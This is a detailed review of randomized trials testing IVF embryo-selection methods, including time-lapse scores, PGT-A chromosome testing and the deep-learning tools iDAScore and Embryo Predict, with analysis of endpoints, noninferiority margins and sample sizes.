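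*Study of comparative performance of general-purpose LLM-based systems in predicting IVF outcomes* tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on written summaries of 1,473 treatment cycles instead of images. The researchers asked the models to predict the number of eggs, the number of usable embryos and whether the patient would become pregnant. An embryologist could not use these predictions, even if they were accurate, to decide which of the patient's embryos to transfer first.

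## Randomized trials of time-lapse scores and chromosome tests

A randomized trial assigns each patient to a selection method by chance, so the groups start out alike. Neither method has already screened the embryos the other chooses from, which removes the main bias in stored records. Researchers have run large trials of two older selection methods, time-lapse scores and chromosome tests. The results are relevant to AI because many image models are trained on the same time-lapse videos, and others on chromosome results.

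### How a time-lapse score ranks embryos

For a rule-based score, an embryologist or a program goes through the video and notes when the embryo reached two cells, three cells and so on. Fixed rules, which the developers worked out from earlier embryos, then turn these times into a score.

Eeva, an automated test for day-three embryos, uses the time between the first few cell divisions to predict which embryos will become usable blastocysts. *Embryo selection*, a review of time-lapse monitoring, describes a study of Eeva by Conaghan and colleagues. About 54% of embryos became usable blastocysts if their second division came 9.33 to 11.45 hours after the first and their third came no more than 1.73 hours after the second, compared with about 13% of the other embryos. Conaghan and colleagues did not report pregnancies, so their results show only that one proxy for live birth (the timing of divisions)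 predicts another (a usable blastocyst).

KIDScore D5, from Vitrolife, ranks blastocysts with a score that combines grades for the inner cell mass and outer layer with the times at which the embryo reached two, three, four and five cells and began to form a blastocyst. In *External validation of a time-lapse model*, which used stored records, blastocysts with the top score had the highest live birth rate, even among those that embryologists had already graded 3BB or better.

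### Trials of time-lapse scores

A time-lapse incubator might improve embryo selection by providing video, and it might help embryos grow better because nobody takes them out for inspection. A 2014 trial by Rubio and colleagues found more pregnancies with time-lapse systems, but it changed both the selection method and the incubation conditions. Later trials tested the two separately.

Bhide, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical effectiveness and safety of time-lapse imaging systems for embryo incubation*, describe a trial led from Queen Mary University of London. It enrolled 1,575 participants at seven centres in the UK and Hong Kong, 525 in each of three groups:

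- **Time-lapse selection:** undisturbed culture in a time-lapse incubator, with selection based on the video.
- **Undisturbed culture:** a time-lapse incubator, but ordinary selection by appearance.
- **Standard care:** an ordinary incubator and selection by appearance.

Live birth rates were 33.7% with time-lapse selection, 36.6% with undisturbed culture alone and 33.0% with standard care. The difference between time-lapse selection and standard care was 0.7 points (97.5% confidence interval −5.9 to 7.3). Bhide and colleagues designed the trial to compare each time-lapse group with standard care, but the effect of selection itself is isolated only by comparing time-lapse selection with undisturbed culture alone. In that comparison, the live birth rate was about 3 points lower with selection, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

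Queen Mary University of London also reports clinical pregnancy rates of 42.2% with time-lapse selection, 40.9% with standard care and 43.4% in the third group. If the trial had stopped at the pregnancy scan, time-lapse selection would have led standard care by 1.3 points, compared with 0.7 points for live births. Chance could easily explain either lead.

The Dutch SelecTIMO trial tested Eeva by randomizing 1,731 couples from 15 clinics to three groups (Kieslinger, Vergouw and colleagues, 2023, *Clinical outcomes of uninterrupted embryo culture with or without time-lapse-based embryo selection*). In one group, embryos were selected using both Eeva and appearance. In the other two, they were selected by appearance alone, with undisturbed culture in one group and interruptions for inspection in the other. All the embryos grew in the same model of time-lapse incubator, and patients were due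 to have a single embryo transferred on day three.

The trial had two main endpoints. One was ongoing pregnancy within 12 months, whether from a fresh transfer, a frozen transfer or natural conception. Like any cumulative rate, it may not reflect the benefit of transferring embryos in a better order. The other, ongoing pregnancy after a fresh single transfer in patients with a good prognosis, does not have that limitation. Its rates were 38.2% with Eeva, 36.8% with undisturbed culture alone and 37.8% with interrupted culture.

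*A double-blind randomized controlled trial investigating a time-lapse algorithm* (Ahlström, Lundin and colleagues, 2022) tested KIDScore D5 at ten Nordic clinics. Every patient had at least two good blastocysts. Embryologists first picked one by its Gardner grade, without knowing which group the patient would join. The clinic transferred that embryo in the control group and the good blastocyst with the highest KIDScore in the other group.

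| Trial | Outcome | Time-lapse score | Appearance, undisturbed culture | Appearance, interrupted culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhide and colleagues | Live birth | 33.7% | 36.6% | 33.0% |
| Kieslinger and colleagues | Ongoing pregnancy within 12 months | 50.8% | 50.9% | 49.4% |
| Ahlström and colleagues | Heartbeat at six to eight weeks | 47.4% | 48.1% | No such group |

The 95% confidence interval for the KIDScore result runs from 8.2 points worse to 6.7 points better. The pandemic slowed recruitment, and the researchers stopped at 776 patients, 47% of their target.

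The score and the embryologists chose different embryos in 42% of cases, and the choice of method could make a difference only in those cases. A 6.7-point gain overall would therefore mean a gain of about 16 points among those patients. The trial's results make a larger gain than that unlikely but do not rule out a smaller one.

A trial could be much smaller if it calculated the score before randomization and enrolled only patients for whom the two choices differed. Ahlström and colleagues had planned for 828 patients per group to detect a rise from 45% to 52%. With disagreement in 42% of cases, the same overall benefit would mean a rise of about 17 percentage points among patients whose two choices differed, and about 140 of them per group would be enough to detect it.

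Kieslinger, Vergouw and colleagues later followed the Dutch pregnancies to birth and reported the results in *Cost-effectiveness of time-lapse monitoring with or without the use of embryo selection* (2026). Live birth rates within the 12-month window were 48.7% with Eeva, 48.4% with undisturbed culture alone and 48.2% with interrupted culture. Miscarriage rates were also similar, at 15.9%, 16.2% and 17.4% of the women. Eeva cost an average of €237 more per couple than the control treatment, although the interval around that estimate included zero. Eeva also took more laboratory time, about 250 seconds per embryo compared with 153.

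The latest Cochrane review of time-lapse systems dates from 2019, before any of these three trials had reported results. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, found no good evidence that the systems were more or less effective than conventional methods, and rated the evidence as low or very low in quality. NICE's *Embryo selection guided by continuous time-lapse sequence as a treatment add-on* (2025), a draft evidence review for English health guidance, found that miscarriages seemed less common when patients got both the selection software and a time-lapse incubator, but not in trials where both groups used time-lapse incubators. NICE also cites two trials from 2022 that compared time-lapse selection with conventional care. Live births were less common with time-lapse in one trial and about as common in the other.

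Investigators from all three large trials are taking part in a joint project to combine the randomized evidence, which Park, Lambalk and colleagues (2025) describe. Pooling would help because none of the trials could have detected a gain of one or two percentage points, and a better order of transfers may not achieve more than that. The existing results do rule out the large improvements that seemed likely when scores were tested on stored records. They apply to scores built from a few timed events, and Bhide and colleagues tested whichever system each centre already used, so a model that learns from the whole video could do better.

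### Births per transfer and births per patient

Clinics usually don't transfer embryos with abnormal chromosome test results, so testing affects both the order of transfers and how many patients have a transfer at all.

The STAR trial, which Munné and colleagues published in 2019, enrolled 661 women aged 25 to 40 who had at least two blastocysts suitable for biopsy. Clinics chose a single frozen embryo for each woman, either with PGT-A or by appearance alone. The endpoint was an ongoing pregnancy at 20 weeks. The rate per transfer was 50% with PGT-A and 46% without, a difference that chance could explain. The rate per woman randomized was 41.8% with PGT-A and 43.5% without.

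The two results differ because fewer women in the PGT-A group had a transfer: 274 of 330, compared with 313 of 331 in the other group. For a single transfer:

pregnancies per patient = share of patients with a transfer × pregnancies per transfer

With PGT-A this is about 0.83 × 0.50 = 0.42, and without it about 0.95 × 0.46 = 0.44.

Even a perfect test can raise the birth rate per transfer without producing more babies. Suppose 100 patients have one blastocyst each. Fifty of the embryos have a 60% chance of birth and the other fifty have no chance. Transferring all 100 would produce about 30 births, a rate of 30% per transfer. If the test ruled out the fifty that can't succeed, the remaining 50 transfers would still produce about 30 births, but the rate would be 60%.

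| What the clinic does | Transfers | Births | Births per transfer | Births per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers every embryo | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| Uses a perfect test | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30% |
| Uses a test that rejects a tenth of the good embryos | 45 | 27 | 60% | 27% |

The perfect test benefits fifty women by sparing them a transfer that was bound to fail, but it doubles the birth rate per transfer only by removing failures from the count. The imperfect test results in three fewer births but has the same rate per transfer, so a clinic that looked only at that rate could not distinguish the two tests.

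*Conflicting Conclusions in PGT-A* (2026) pooled 11 randomized and non-randomized studies of PGT-A, which tests embryos for missing or extra chromosomes. Births per transfer were 21% higher with PGT-A (confidence interval 5% to 40%), but births per treatment cycle or egg retrieval were only 4% higher (confidence interval from 9% lower to 18% higher).

### The Chinese trial with cumulative birth as its endpoint

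STAR counted only the first transfer, so it could not show what happens when a clinic sets aside embryos that a patient might have used later. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Live Birth with or without Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy*. They randomized 1,212 women aged 20 to 37 at 14 Chinese centres, all with at least three good blastocysts. In the PGT-A group, embryologists chose three blastocysts by appearance and tested them, and doctors transferred the euploid ones. In the other group, doctors could transfer all three. In both groups, doctors transferred one embryo at a time, for up to a year.

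In the PGT-A group, 77.2% of the women had a baby, compared with 81.8% in the conventional IVF group. This is a difference of 4.6 points in favour of conventional IVF, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 9.2 points. Yan and colleagues aimed to show that conventional IVF was no more than 7 points worse than PGT-A, and the result clearly met that standard.

The women in the PGT-A group needed fewer transfers but also had fewer embryos available. About 70% of their tested embryos were euploid, so they had an average of two to transfer instead of three. Only five had a third transfer, compared with 49 in the conventional group. If every woman is counted as having had a first transfer, the PGT-A group had about 64 births per 100 transfers and the conventional group about 59, even though the PGT-A group had fewer births per patient. Yan and colleagues found no significant difference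 in births at any single transfer, so analyzing each transfer separately would not have shown the PGT-A group's lower total.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the lost births. First, some embryos that could have led to births may not have been transferred, because the protocol excluded mosaic embryos, which have both normal and abnormal cells, and some other test results may have been wrong. Second, biopsy, which only embryos in the PGT-A group underwent, may harm an embryo.

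The main objection to the trial is that it tested only three embryos per woman, although the women had about seven good ones on average. NICE's *Pre-implantation genetic testing for aneuploidy as a fertility treatment add-on* (2026) set the trial's findings aside for this reason. In ordinary practice, a clinic would test all of a patient's embryos, and a patient who lost one to an abnormal result would often have another. A later analysis by Yan and colleagues supports the objection. When they counted every transfer and natural conception within the year, including transfers of embryos outside the original three, 85.3% of the PGT-A group and 82.5% of the conventional group had a baby, a difference that was also not significant.

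The trial therefore gives a good estimate of how filtering affects a fixed set of three embryos, but a poor one for women who have many more. Its participants were young and had unusually large cohorts of embryos. A patient with only two or three blastocysts has no spare to replace one that the clinic wrongly rejects.

### Transferring embryos without acting on the test

A non-selection study records the outcomes that are missing when clinics act on PGT-A results. An embryologist biopsies the embryos, but the clinic chooses which one to transfer by appearance, without using the chromosome results. The researchers later compare the transferred embryo's result with the outcome of the transfer.

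Palmer, Chavez-Badiola and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence guided feedback improve embryologists' selection of euploid embryos*, combine the counts from three such trials and one study in which the abnormal result was known before the transfer. Of 267 transferred embryos with a fully aneuploid result, three (1.1%) led to a live birth. With so few births, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 3.3%. In one of the trials, about 65% of euploid embryos led to a birth. Several of the paper's authors have interests in companies that develop embryo-ranking technology, but the count comes from other groups' studies.

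Predicting failure from a fully aneuploid result was therefore wrong in about one in 90 transfers, and predicting birth from a euploid result was wrong in about one in three. When developers labelled aneuploid embryos as failures in their training data, few of those labels are likely to have been false, at least for embryos in which every sampled cell was abnormal.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee more births per patient. At these rates, PGT-A would have an AUC of about 0.86 for live birth in a group with equal numbers of euploid and aneuploid embryos. In outside tests, iDAScore's AUC was 0.66 to 0.70, though on different mixes of embryos. PGT-A appears to predict live birth much better than the image model, yet neither STAR nor the main analysis of the Chinese trial found more pregnancies or births per patient with PGT-A.

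Mosaic results, which rest on a sample of about five to ten cells, predict failure much less reliably. Yan and colleagues cite studies in which 30% to 47% of mosaic embryos led to a live birth. One reason, according to Gleicher and colleagues, is that after the blastocyst stage, the cells that form the fetus can eliminate abnormal cells among them, while the outer layer, where the biopsy is taken, does so much less.

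Most of the potential births lost in the Chinese trial seem to have been from mosaic embryos. Its laboratories found 311 aneuploid and 211 mosaic embryos. Transferring all the aneuploid ones would have produced about three babies at a birth rate of 1%, while transferring all the mosaic ones would have produced between 63 and 99 at a rate of 30% to 47%. These are rough upper estimates of the births lost to the policy, because many of the women had a baby from another embryo, and clinics that transfer mosaic embryos may pick the most promising ones, which would raise the birth rates they report.

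Gleicher and colleagues believe that PGT-A has led clinics to discard hundreds of thousands of embryos with decent chances. The non-selection results make this hard to believe for fully aneuploid embryos, but it is more plausible for mosaic ones. A clinic can avoid much of the loss by keeping mosaic embryos and transferring them last. An AI model that predicts ploidy would avoid the biopsy, but if its training data labeled mosaic embryos as abnormal, it would learn to reject them too.

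### Older patients and miscarriage

Defenders of PGT-A argue that the trials in young women tested it in the group least likely to benefit. A larger share of older women's embryos are aneuploid, so without a test they face more failed transfers and miscarriages before a normal embryo is transferred.

STAR gives this argument some support. Among women aged 35 to 40, the ongoing pregnancy rate per transfer was 51% with PGT-A and 37% without. This was a subgroup analysis, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers counted every woman randomized. NICE concluded there was not enough evidence of a benefit for older women. Yan and colleagues cite two earlier trials in women over 36, neither of which found a higher cumulative live birth rate.

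A newer pilot trial, *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Versus Morphological Selection in Women Aged 35–42* (2025), found a higher cumulative live birth rate with PGT-A in an analysis of everyone randomized. However, the trial was small, the difference was not statistically significant, and the PGT-A group had frozen transfers while the control group had fresh ones. The results are a good reason to run a larger trial in this age group, but they do not establish whether PGT-A raises the live birth rate.

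For older women, the policy on mosaic embryos may matter as much as the decision to test. NICE describes a 2022 model by Scriven in which excluding embryos with intermediate (mosaic) results could lower the chance of a first birth from a full cycle. Excluding only uniformly aneuploid embryos could be cost-effective in women over 40. The model used hypothetical patients, and NICE considered its limitations serious.

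The evidence on miscarriage is more favorable to PGT-A. In the Chinese trial, 8.7% of pregnancies in the PGT-A group ended in a loss after the clinical pregnancy stage, compared with 12.6% in the conventional group. Per 100 women randomized, that is about four fewer losses, but also nearly five fewer women with a baby. Some patients might accept that trade-off, especially after earlier miscarriages, and those with more embryos to test may not lose any chance of a birth.

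The HFEA accepts that PGT-A reduces miscarriage for most patients, but NICE called the effect uncertain because, in its reading, the confidence intervals in the studies behind the HFEA's view all included no difference. The interval in the Chinese trial narrowly excluded no difference, but miscarriage was a secondary outcome, and Yan and colleagues caution against drawing definitive conclusions from secondary outcomes.

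A benefit seems most likely for couples with repeated miscarriages, but the newest studies of them are not randomized. In *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Improves Cumulative Live Birth Rate*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked back at 1,039 such couples who had IVF and reported more births and fewer miscarriages with PGT-A. Couples who choose testing may differ from those who don't, for example in how many embryos they expect to have.

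*PGT-A versus expectant management for fertile patients with recurrent pregnancy loss* (2026) compared IVF with chromosome testing (PGT-A) to trying again naturally, in fertile patients who had lost at least one pregnancy with abnormal chromosomes. In 71 matched pairs, within 12 months, 52.1% of the PGT-A patients had conceived a pregnancy that led to a birth, compared with 81.7% of those who tried naturally. After five years, the shares with a baby were similar, at 94.4% and 87.3%. Early miscarriage affected 7.4% of pregnancies with PGT-A and 12.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the delay probably comes from IVF itself, so the comparison is little help in deciding whether patients who already need IVF should add the test.

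## Randomized trials of deep learning selection

Unlike the time-lapse scores, deep learning software learns from the whole image or video. Two trials, one in Australia and Europe and the other in the United States, have compared such software with embryologists, each in more than 400 patients. Neither showed that the software raises pregnancy rates. Only the American trial showed noninferiority, meaning that the software was not worse by more than a margin set in advance, and its margin was twice as wide as the other trial's.

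### How the VISA trial worked

VISA, short for "eValuating iDA Selection Ability", tested iDAScore at 14 clinics in Australia, Denmark, Sweden and the UK. Vitrolife, which sells the software, funded the trial, and Peter Illingworth of the clinic group Virtus Health led it. According to the trial's entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR), *Evaluation of the role of an artificial intelligence system (iDA) in embryo* (2020), women up to about 42 were eligible if they had at least two early blastocysts on day five. The clinics excluded patients who used donated eggs, planned to have their embryos genetically tested or seemed likely to produce few blastocysts.

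The trial randomized patients on day five, after their embryos had grown, so the two groups of 533 patients differed only in how the clinic chose the embryo. In the control group, an embryologist chose by Gardner grade, following a written ranking guideline. In the other group, the clinic had to use the embryo with the highest iDAScore, according to a copy of the trial's American registration on Syfrah (2021), a website that republishes such records. If the clinic froze all of a patient's embryos, it warmed the chosen one first. The patients and the staff treating them did not know which method the clinic had used.

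The main endpoint was a fetal heartbeat after the first transfer, and live birth was a secondary one. The investigators set the margin at 5 percentage points.

### A trial planned for a better result

Scans showed a heartbeat in 248 of 533 patients in the software group (46.5%) and 257 of 533 in the control group (48.2%), according to the British Health Research Authority's *Evaluating iDA on day 5*. Dirican gives the difference as −1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −7.7 to 4.3). To show noninferiority, the whole interval had to lie above −5, the largest shortfall the investigators had agreed to accept. It extended below that limit, so the software could be worse than embryologists by more than the accepted margin, though it could also be slightly better.

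Some summaries of the trial obscure its failure to show noninferiority. The Health Research Authority page calls the rates "comparable" and says that the software could save time "without compromising clinical outcomes". Vitrolife's *Revealing the potential* (2024), a leaflet about the trial, calls them "similar". The observed rates were similar, but without a finding of noninferiority, the trial did not establish that outcomes were not compromised. The leaflet also quotes an investigator who suggests that the software might shorten the time to pregnancy, which VISA did not measure because the software chose only the first embryo.

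In *Can AI pick IVF embryos as well as a human?*, a Medical Xpress article for the general public, the investigators wrote more directly that the trial had not proved noninferiority. They explained that success rates were much higher than expected, so a conclusive trial would have needed almost 8,000 patients.

The registration makes it possible to check this explanation. The investigators expected a heartbeat in 35.4% of the control group and assumed that the software would do 5 points better. For a 90% chance of showing noninferiority, the usual formula is:

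patients per group = 10.5 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁ + margin)²

Here p₁ is the embryologists' success rate and p₂ is the software's. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is 0.05². If the software's rate is 5 percentage points higher, the denominator is 0.10², so the trial needs about a quarter as many patients.

| Assumption | Embryologists | Software | Patients needed in both groups |
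|---|---|---|---|
| The investigators' plan | 35.4% | 40.4% | 988 |
| Higher success rates, software still 5 points better | 48.2% | 53.2% | About 1,050 |
| Planned success rate, no difference | 35.4% | 35.4% | About 3,850 |
| Higher success rates, no difference | 48.2% | 48.2% | About 4,200 |
| The rates VISA observed | 48.2% | 46.5% | About 9,600 |

The higher success rates alone would have added only about 60 patients to the plan. VISA was too small mainly because its planners expected the software to perform better than the other method. If the two methods had been equally good, a trial of its size would have shown noninferiority only about 37% of the time. If the observed shortfall is real, the formula gives about 7,100 patients for an 80% chance of showing noninferiority and 9,600 for a 90% chance, which is close to the investigators' figure of almost 8,000.

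The planners' optimism probably came from retrospective comparisons. The investigators write in Medical Xpress that these had suggested the software might outdo human experts. Kragh and Karstoft's simulation showed that such comparisons put embryologists at a disadvantage, so this bias may have influenced how large the planners made the trial.

### Births in VISA

In the software group, 212 patients (39.8%) had a baby from the first transfer, compared with 232 (43.5%) in the control group. The difference is −3.8 percentage points, and a standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about −9.7 to 2.2. This result does not prove harm or equivalence, but it makes a large benefit unlikely because the interval excludes gains of more than about 2 points.

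A noninferiority trial with a 5-point margin on births would need about 3,100 patients, nearly three times as many as VISA had, to have an 80% chance of success if the methods were equal.

The software group had nine fewer pregnancies with a heartbeat than the control group and 20 fewer births, so the gap grew by 11 between the scan and delivery. In the software group, 36 of the 248 pregnancies with a heartbeat (14.5%) have no recorded birth, compared with 25 of 257 (9.7%) in the control group. A network trained on heartbeats could produce this pattern if it favoured embryos whose pregnancies are less likely to last.

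Chance is also a plausible explanation, since the interval for the difference in losses runs from about 1 point fewer to 10 points more with the software. Incomplete follow-up is another plausible explanation. Clinics learned about births by telephoning the patients, according to ANZCTR, and the Health Research Authority page divides the births by all 533 patients in each group without a count of patients the clinics could not reach. A birth the clinic never heard about would therefore look like a lost pregnancy. If five of the 36 apparent losses in the software group were unrecorded births, the gap in losses would shrink from 4.8 points to 2.8.

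In the stored records from Wuhan, by contrast, pregnancies from high-scoring embryos were more likely to last. This and the small numbers in VISA make it hard to believe in a real effect on later losses without more data. But a trial that ended at the scan would have found a shortfall of 1.7 points and missed the larger one that came later.

VISA also tested the concern that software might favour male embryos. The investigators found no change in the sex ratio.

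### The patients for whom the choice mattered

The software and the embryologist chose the same embryo in 65.8% of cases. As in the KIDScore trial, any true effect must come from the other 34.2%, so the effect among those patients would be about three times as large as it is overall. On this basis, using the software's choice resulted in about 5 fewer pregnancies with a fetal heartbeat and 11 fewer births per 100 patients for whom the two choices differed. The interval for births is very wide, from about 28 fewer to 6 more.

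By the same arithmetic, an overall loss of 5 points, the most that VISA's investigators would accept, is a loss of almost 15 points among the patients who received a different embryo. High agreement between a program and the embryologist also makes it easier for a poor program to pass. If a program made the embryologist's choice for 95 patients in 100 and chose an embryo that could not produce a pregnancy for the other five, there would be only 2.4 fewer pregnancies per 100 patients at VISA's success rates, well inside the margin.

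Analyzing only the roughly 365 patients for whom the two methods chose different embryos could also make VISA's data more informative. If these patients' average birth rate was similar to everyone else's and the methods were equally effective, this analysis would have about an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-percentage-point loss in births across all patients. VISA's existing records may therefore be as informative on this question as a 3,100-patient trial.

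That analysis would need a record of which embryo the software and the embryologist each chose for every patient, with both choices made without knowledge of the outcome. The investigators' article suggests that such a record exists, because it describes both making a selection for every patient. It is unclear whether outsiders could run the analysis. ANZCTR lists the patient data as available case by case at the sponsor's discretion, but according to the American registration copied by Syfrah, the investigators will not share them.

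### LOTUS

The American trial, LOTUS, tested a different product in a different role. Power's *Hera System for Infertility (LOTUS Trial)* lists the company Alife Health as its sponsor, and a US Food and Drug Administration file (FDA, 2026) confirms that the trial tested Alife's image model, now called Embryo Predict. The model scores a picture of the embryo, then adjusts the score for the patient's age, the use of donor eggs and the number of days the embryo took to become a blastocyst.

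The software replaced the embryologist's choice in VISA but only advised the embryologist in LOTUS. Embryologists in LOTUS saw the scores after they had graded the embryos and decided which were fit for transfer. Embryologists and doctors could reject the top-scoring embryo, and did so for 25 of the 133 patients analyzed in the software group. Nineteen of those 25 patients (76%) became pregnant, compared with 78 of the 108 (72%) who received the top-scoring embryo. These numbers are too small to show whether the staff were right to intervene.

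Software that advises an embryologist is safer than software that replaces one, because the embryologist can catch gross errors. But letting embryologists override the software also makes the two groups' results more similar. If embryologists ignored every score, any software would look noninferior in a large enough trial. LOTUS therefore provides little evidence about how the software would perform alone.

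Seven clinics enrolled 444 women between 2022 and 2024. The main analysis covered 283 of them, 133 with the software and 150 without. It included only patients who had a transfer and at least two suitable blastocysts to choose from, which the clinics did not yet know when they randomized them. Excluding more than a third of the participants after randomization can unbalance a trial. The risk seems small here, since scores cannot change how many good embryos a patient has, and the FDA file shows similar ages and body weights in the two groups.

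In LOTUS, the rate of fetal heartbeat was 72.9% with the software (97 of 133) and 68.0% without it (102 of 150), a difference of 4.9 points (interval −5.7 to 15.6). The software counted as noninferior because Alife had set a margin of 10 points, but the file states that the data do "not support improved clinical pregnancy outcomes".

These results can't show whether the software affected births. The endpoint in the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registration is a heartbeat at six to eight weeks, and Power lists follow-up of no more than eight weeks. The FDA file contains no data on births.

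The results by age also leave it unclear who might benefit. Chang (2026) argues in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* that AI may have most to offer patients aged 40 and over, because the software's AUC in stored records rises with age. In LOTUS, the software group did 8 points better among women under 35, 9 points worse at ages 35 to 37 and 12 points better above 37. The oldest group had only 57 women across both arms, so this irregular pattern is probably noise.

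### Two margins, two verdicts

Chang calls the results of VISA and LOTUS divergent and concludes that clinics should judge each product separately. This is sound, since the products differ in their inputs and training. But the results differ less than the verdicts do, because both verdicts would reverse if each trial had used the other's margin.

| Result | Lower end of the interval | With a 5-point margin | With a 10-point margin |
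|---|---|---|---|
| VISA, heartbeat | −7.7 | Noninferiority not shown | Noninferior |
| VISA, live birth | −9.7 | Noninferiority not shown | Noninferior |
| LOTUS, heartbeat | −5.7 | Noninferiority not shown | Noninferior |

Alife's 10-point margin accepts the loss of up to one pregnancy for every ten patients. Relative to success rates, it is close to VISA's 5-point margin, because Alife's patients had better prospects. Ten points is about 15% of the 68.0% success rate in the LOTUS control group, and 5 points is about 14% of the 35.4% that VISA's planners expected. Alife could defend the wider margin on that ground, but a patient loses the same thing whether her clinic's average is high or low.

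The 6.6-point difference between the two trials' estimates could easily be due to chance. Pooling the estimates gives an effect close to zero, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The pooled result is only a rough guide, because it averages two different products used in different ways.

The tolerable loss depends on what the clinic gains. In VISA, ranking took an average of 21 seconds with the software and 208 seconds by hand. The Health Research Authority page implies that these times are per patient, which would save a clinic about three minutes per patient, or 52 hours per 1,000 patients. Dirican gives the times per embryo, which would make the saving larger. If the times are per patient, a 5-point margin allows the loss of up to one first-transfer pregnancy for each hour of laboratory work saved. Some of those patients would have a baby from a later embryo, so the eventual loss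 would be smaller, but I doubt that many patients would choose a 5-point margin just to save laboratory time.

### Alife's reader study

The FDA file also describes ROVER, a study in which the software and five embryologists chose embryos for 1,257 simulated patients. Alife assembled each patient's set of embryos from 438 real ones that clinics had already transferred, matching them by the mother's age, race and chromosome testing. The embryos chosen by the software had led to a heartbeat 62.3% of the time, compared with 61.0% for those chosen by the embryologists.

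Of the 438 embryos in the pool, 62.6% had produced a heartbeat, so neither the software nor the embryologists did visibly better than a random draw from the pool, unless successful embryos happened to appear in fewer cohorts than the others. In the LOTUS records, the same software had an AUC of about 0.72, well above chance. The difference may partly arise because the score includes age, which raises the AUC but doesn't help within cohorts matched for age.

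When all five embryologists agreed on an embryo and the software selected a different one, the software's choice did better, at 63.1% against 54.5% in 255 cohorts. This may be evidence that the software detects something embryologists miss, but it could also reflect the selection bias that Kragh and Karstoft described, because embryologists had already chosen all these embryos for transfer. The FDA file warns against reading statistical significance into ROVER's secondary comparisons.

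### Smaller trials

Vitrolife also compared iDAScore with its older product, KIDScore D5. *Comparison of the deep learning tool iDAScore® and the current annotation model* (Bohlin, Kurkkio and colleagues, 2024) randomized patients at two Swedish clinics who had at least two good blastocysts. Embryologists used KIDScore D5 for 62 patients and iDAScore for 64. The clinical pregnancy rate was 50.0% in both groups.

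Equal percentages in groups this small are only weak evidence that the two scores work equally well. The margin of error is about 17 percentage points in either direction, and the abstract does not report births. The registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Comparing KIDScore™ D5 and iDAScore®. The KiDA Study*, describes the study as a pilot for planning a larger trial. It lists 165 participants, 39 more than the abstract compares, perhaps because some did not have two good blastocysts. The main practical difference between the scores is that iDAScore does not need staff to mark times on the video.

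Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* mentions a small randomized trial from 2025 in which AI did at least as well as traditional selection. The article does not name the trial or give its results, so this is weak evidence compared with VISA and LOTUS. In the article, embryologist Mina Alikani says that AI has not yet produced superior results.

*AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) similarly concludes that AI has done no better than embryologists in randomized trials. The headline overstates the evidence, since LOTUS met its target, although the margin it used was generous.

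### Trials in progress

VISA and LOTUS both stopped at the first transfer, where a better ranking has only one chance to help. A trial at Brussels IVF follows each patient's whole cohort of embryos. Its registration on Syfrah (2025) lists a planned enrollment of 1,325 patients whose usable embryos are all frozen. Either an embryologist or iDAScore ranks the embryos, and the clinic transfers them one at a time in that order.

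TrialX describes the fixed order the embryologists follow to rank embryos. An embryo frozen on day five ranks above one frozen on day six. The next criteria are expansion, the outer layer and the inner cell mass. If two embryos are still equal, the embryologist consults the time-lapse video. This method therefore ranks the control group's embryos more carefully than the Gardner grade alone would.

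The main endpoint is the number of transfers a patient needs before a heartbeat appears, the kind of outcome that a better order is most likely to improve. If transfers per patient have a standard deviation of about 0.8, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 12 transfers per 100 patients. In the earlier two-embryo example, a perfect order required 20 fewer transfers per 100 patients than the reverse order. The reduction from an embryologist's order would be smaller, perhaps too small for the trial to detect.

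The listed endpoints do not include live birth, so the trial may not reveal any extra miscarriages after the seven-week scan. The secondary endpoints include the cumulative pregnancy rate within a year of egg retrieval. The investigators expect to finish in October 2029.

A trial registered by Sun Yat-Sen Memorial Hospital in Guangzhou uses live birth as its main endpoint. Syfrah (2026) lists 520 participants, who are aged 35 to 43 or have had at least two pregnancy losses. In one group, embryologists choose embryos by their appearance and how quickly they became blastocysts. In the other, the laboratory sequences DNA that each embryo shed into its culture medium, and an AI model combines the chromosome findings with the embryo's grade and day of development into one score.

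This trial does not test image analysis. If more women in the AI group have babies, the benefit could come from the DNA test, from how the model combines the information, or from both. A third group in which embryologists saw the DNA results without the AI score would have separated these effects.

The trial is also small for its endpoint. With 260 women in each group and a birth rate of around 40%, it has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if that gain is at least about 12 percentage points. The investigators also plan to record births from up to three transfers within a year, miscarriages before 12 weeks and the babies' health until a year after birth. These results would fill gaps left by VISA and LOTUS, even if the main comparison is inconclusive.

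### Software versions and the trial calendar

| Trial | First patient | Last result for the main endpoint | End of follow-up | Births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISA | August 2020 | January 2023 | November 2023 | Secondary endpoint |
| Brussels | December 2025 | December 2028 (expected) | October 2029 (expected) | Not a listed endpoint |
| Guangzhou | April 2026 (planned) | April 2030 (expected) | March 2032 (expected) | Main endpoint |

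The product changed between May 2019, when the VISA investigators sought ethical approval, and August 2024, when they published their results. In the summary of the 2020 registration, it still appears as IVY, the name of the earlier model. By 2023, Lassen and colleagues had described version 2 of iDAScore. In Vitrolife's leaflet, the company's data science manager, Jørgen Berntsen, presents it as good news that the version in the trial "has already been improved". Chang lists version 2 as the current product, so clinics can buy software that VISA did not test.

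The investigators say in Medical Xpress that they doubt randomized trials, which take years, are the best way to study a technology that changes so fast. They want to find other methods that are still clinically valid.

Enrolling patients in VISA took 26 months, while the wait between the last scan and the last birth was about nine, which weakens the case against waiting for births. The larger obstacle to a birth endpoint is the number of patients it requires. VISA enrolled about 41 a month, and at that pace a trial of 3,100 would need more than six years to recruit. With three times as many clinics, recruitment would take about as long as it did in VISA. A trial that randomized only patients for whom the software and the embryologist disagree would need about 360, but clinics would have to screen roughly 1,050 to find them.

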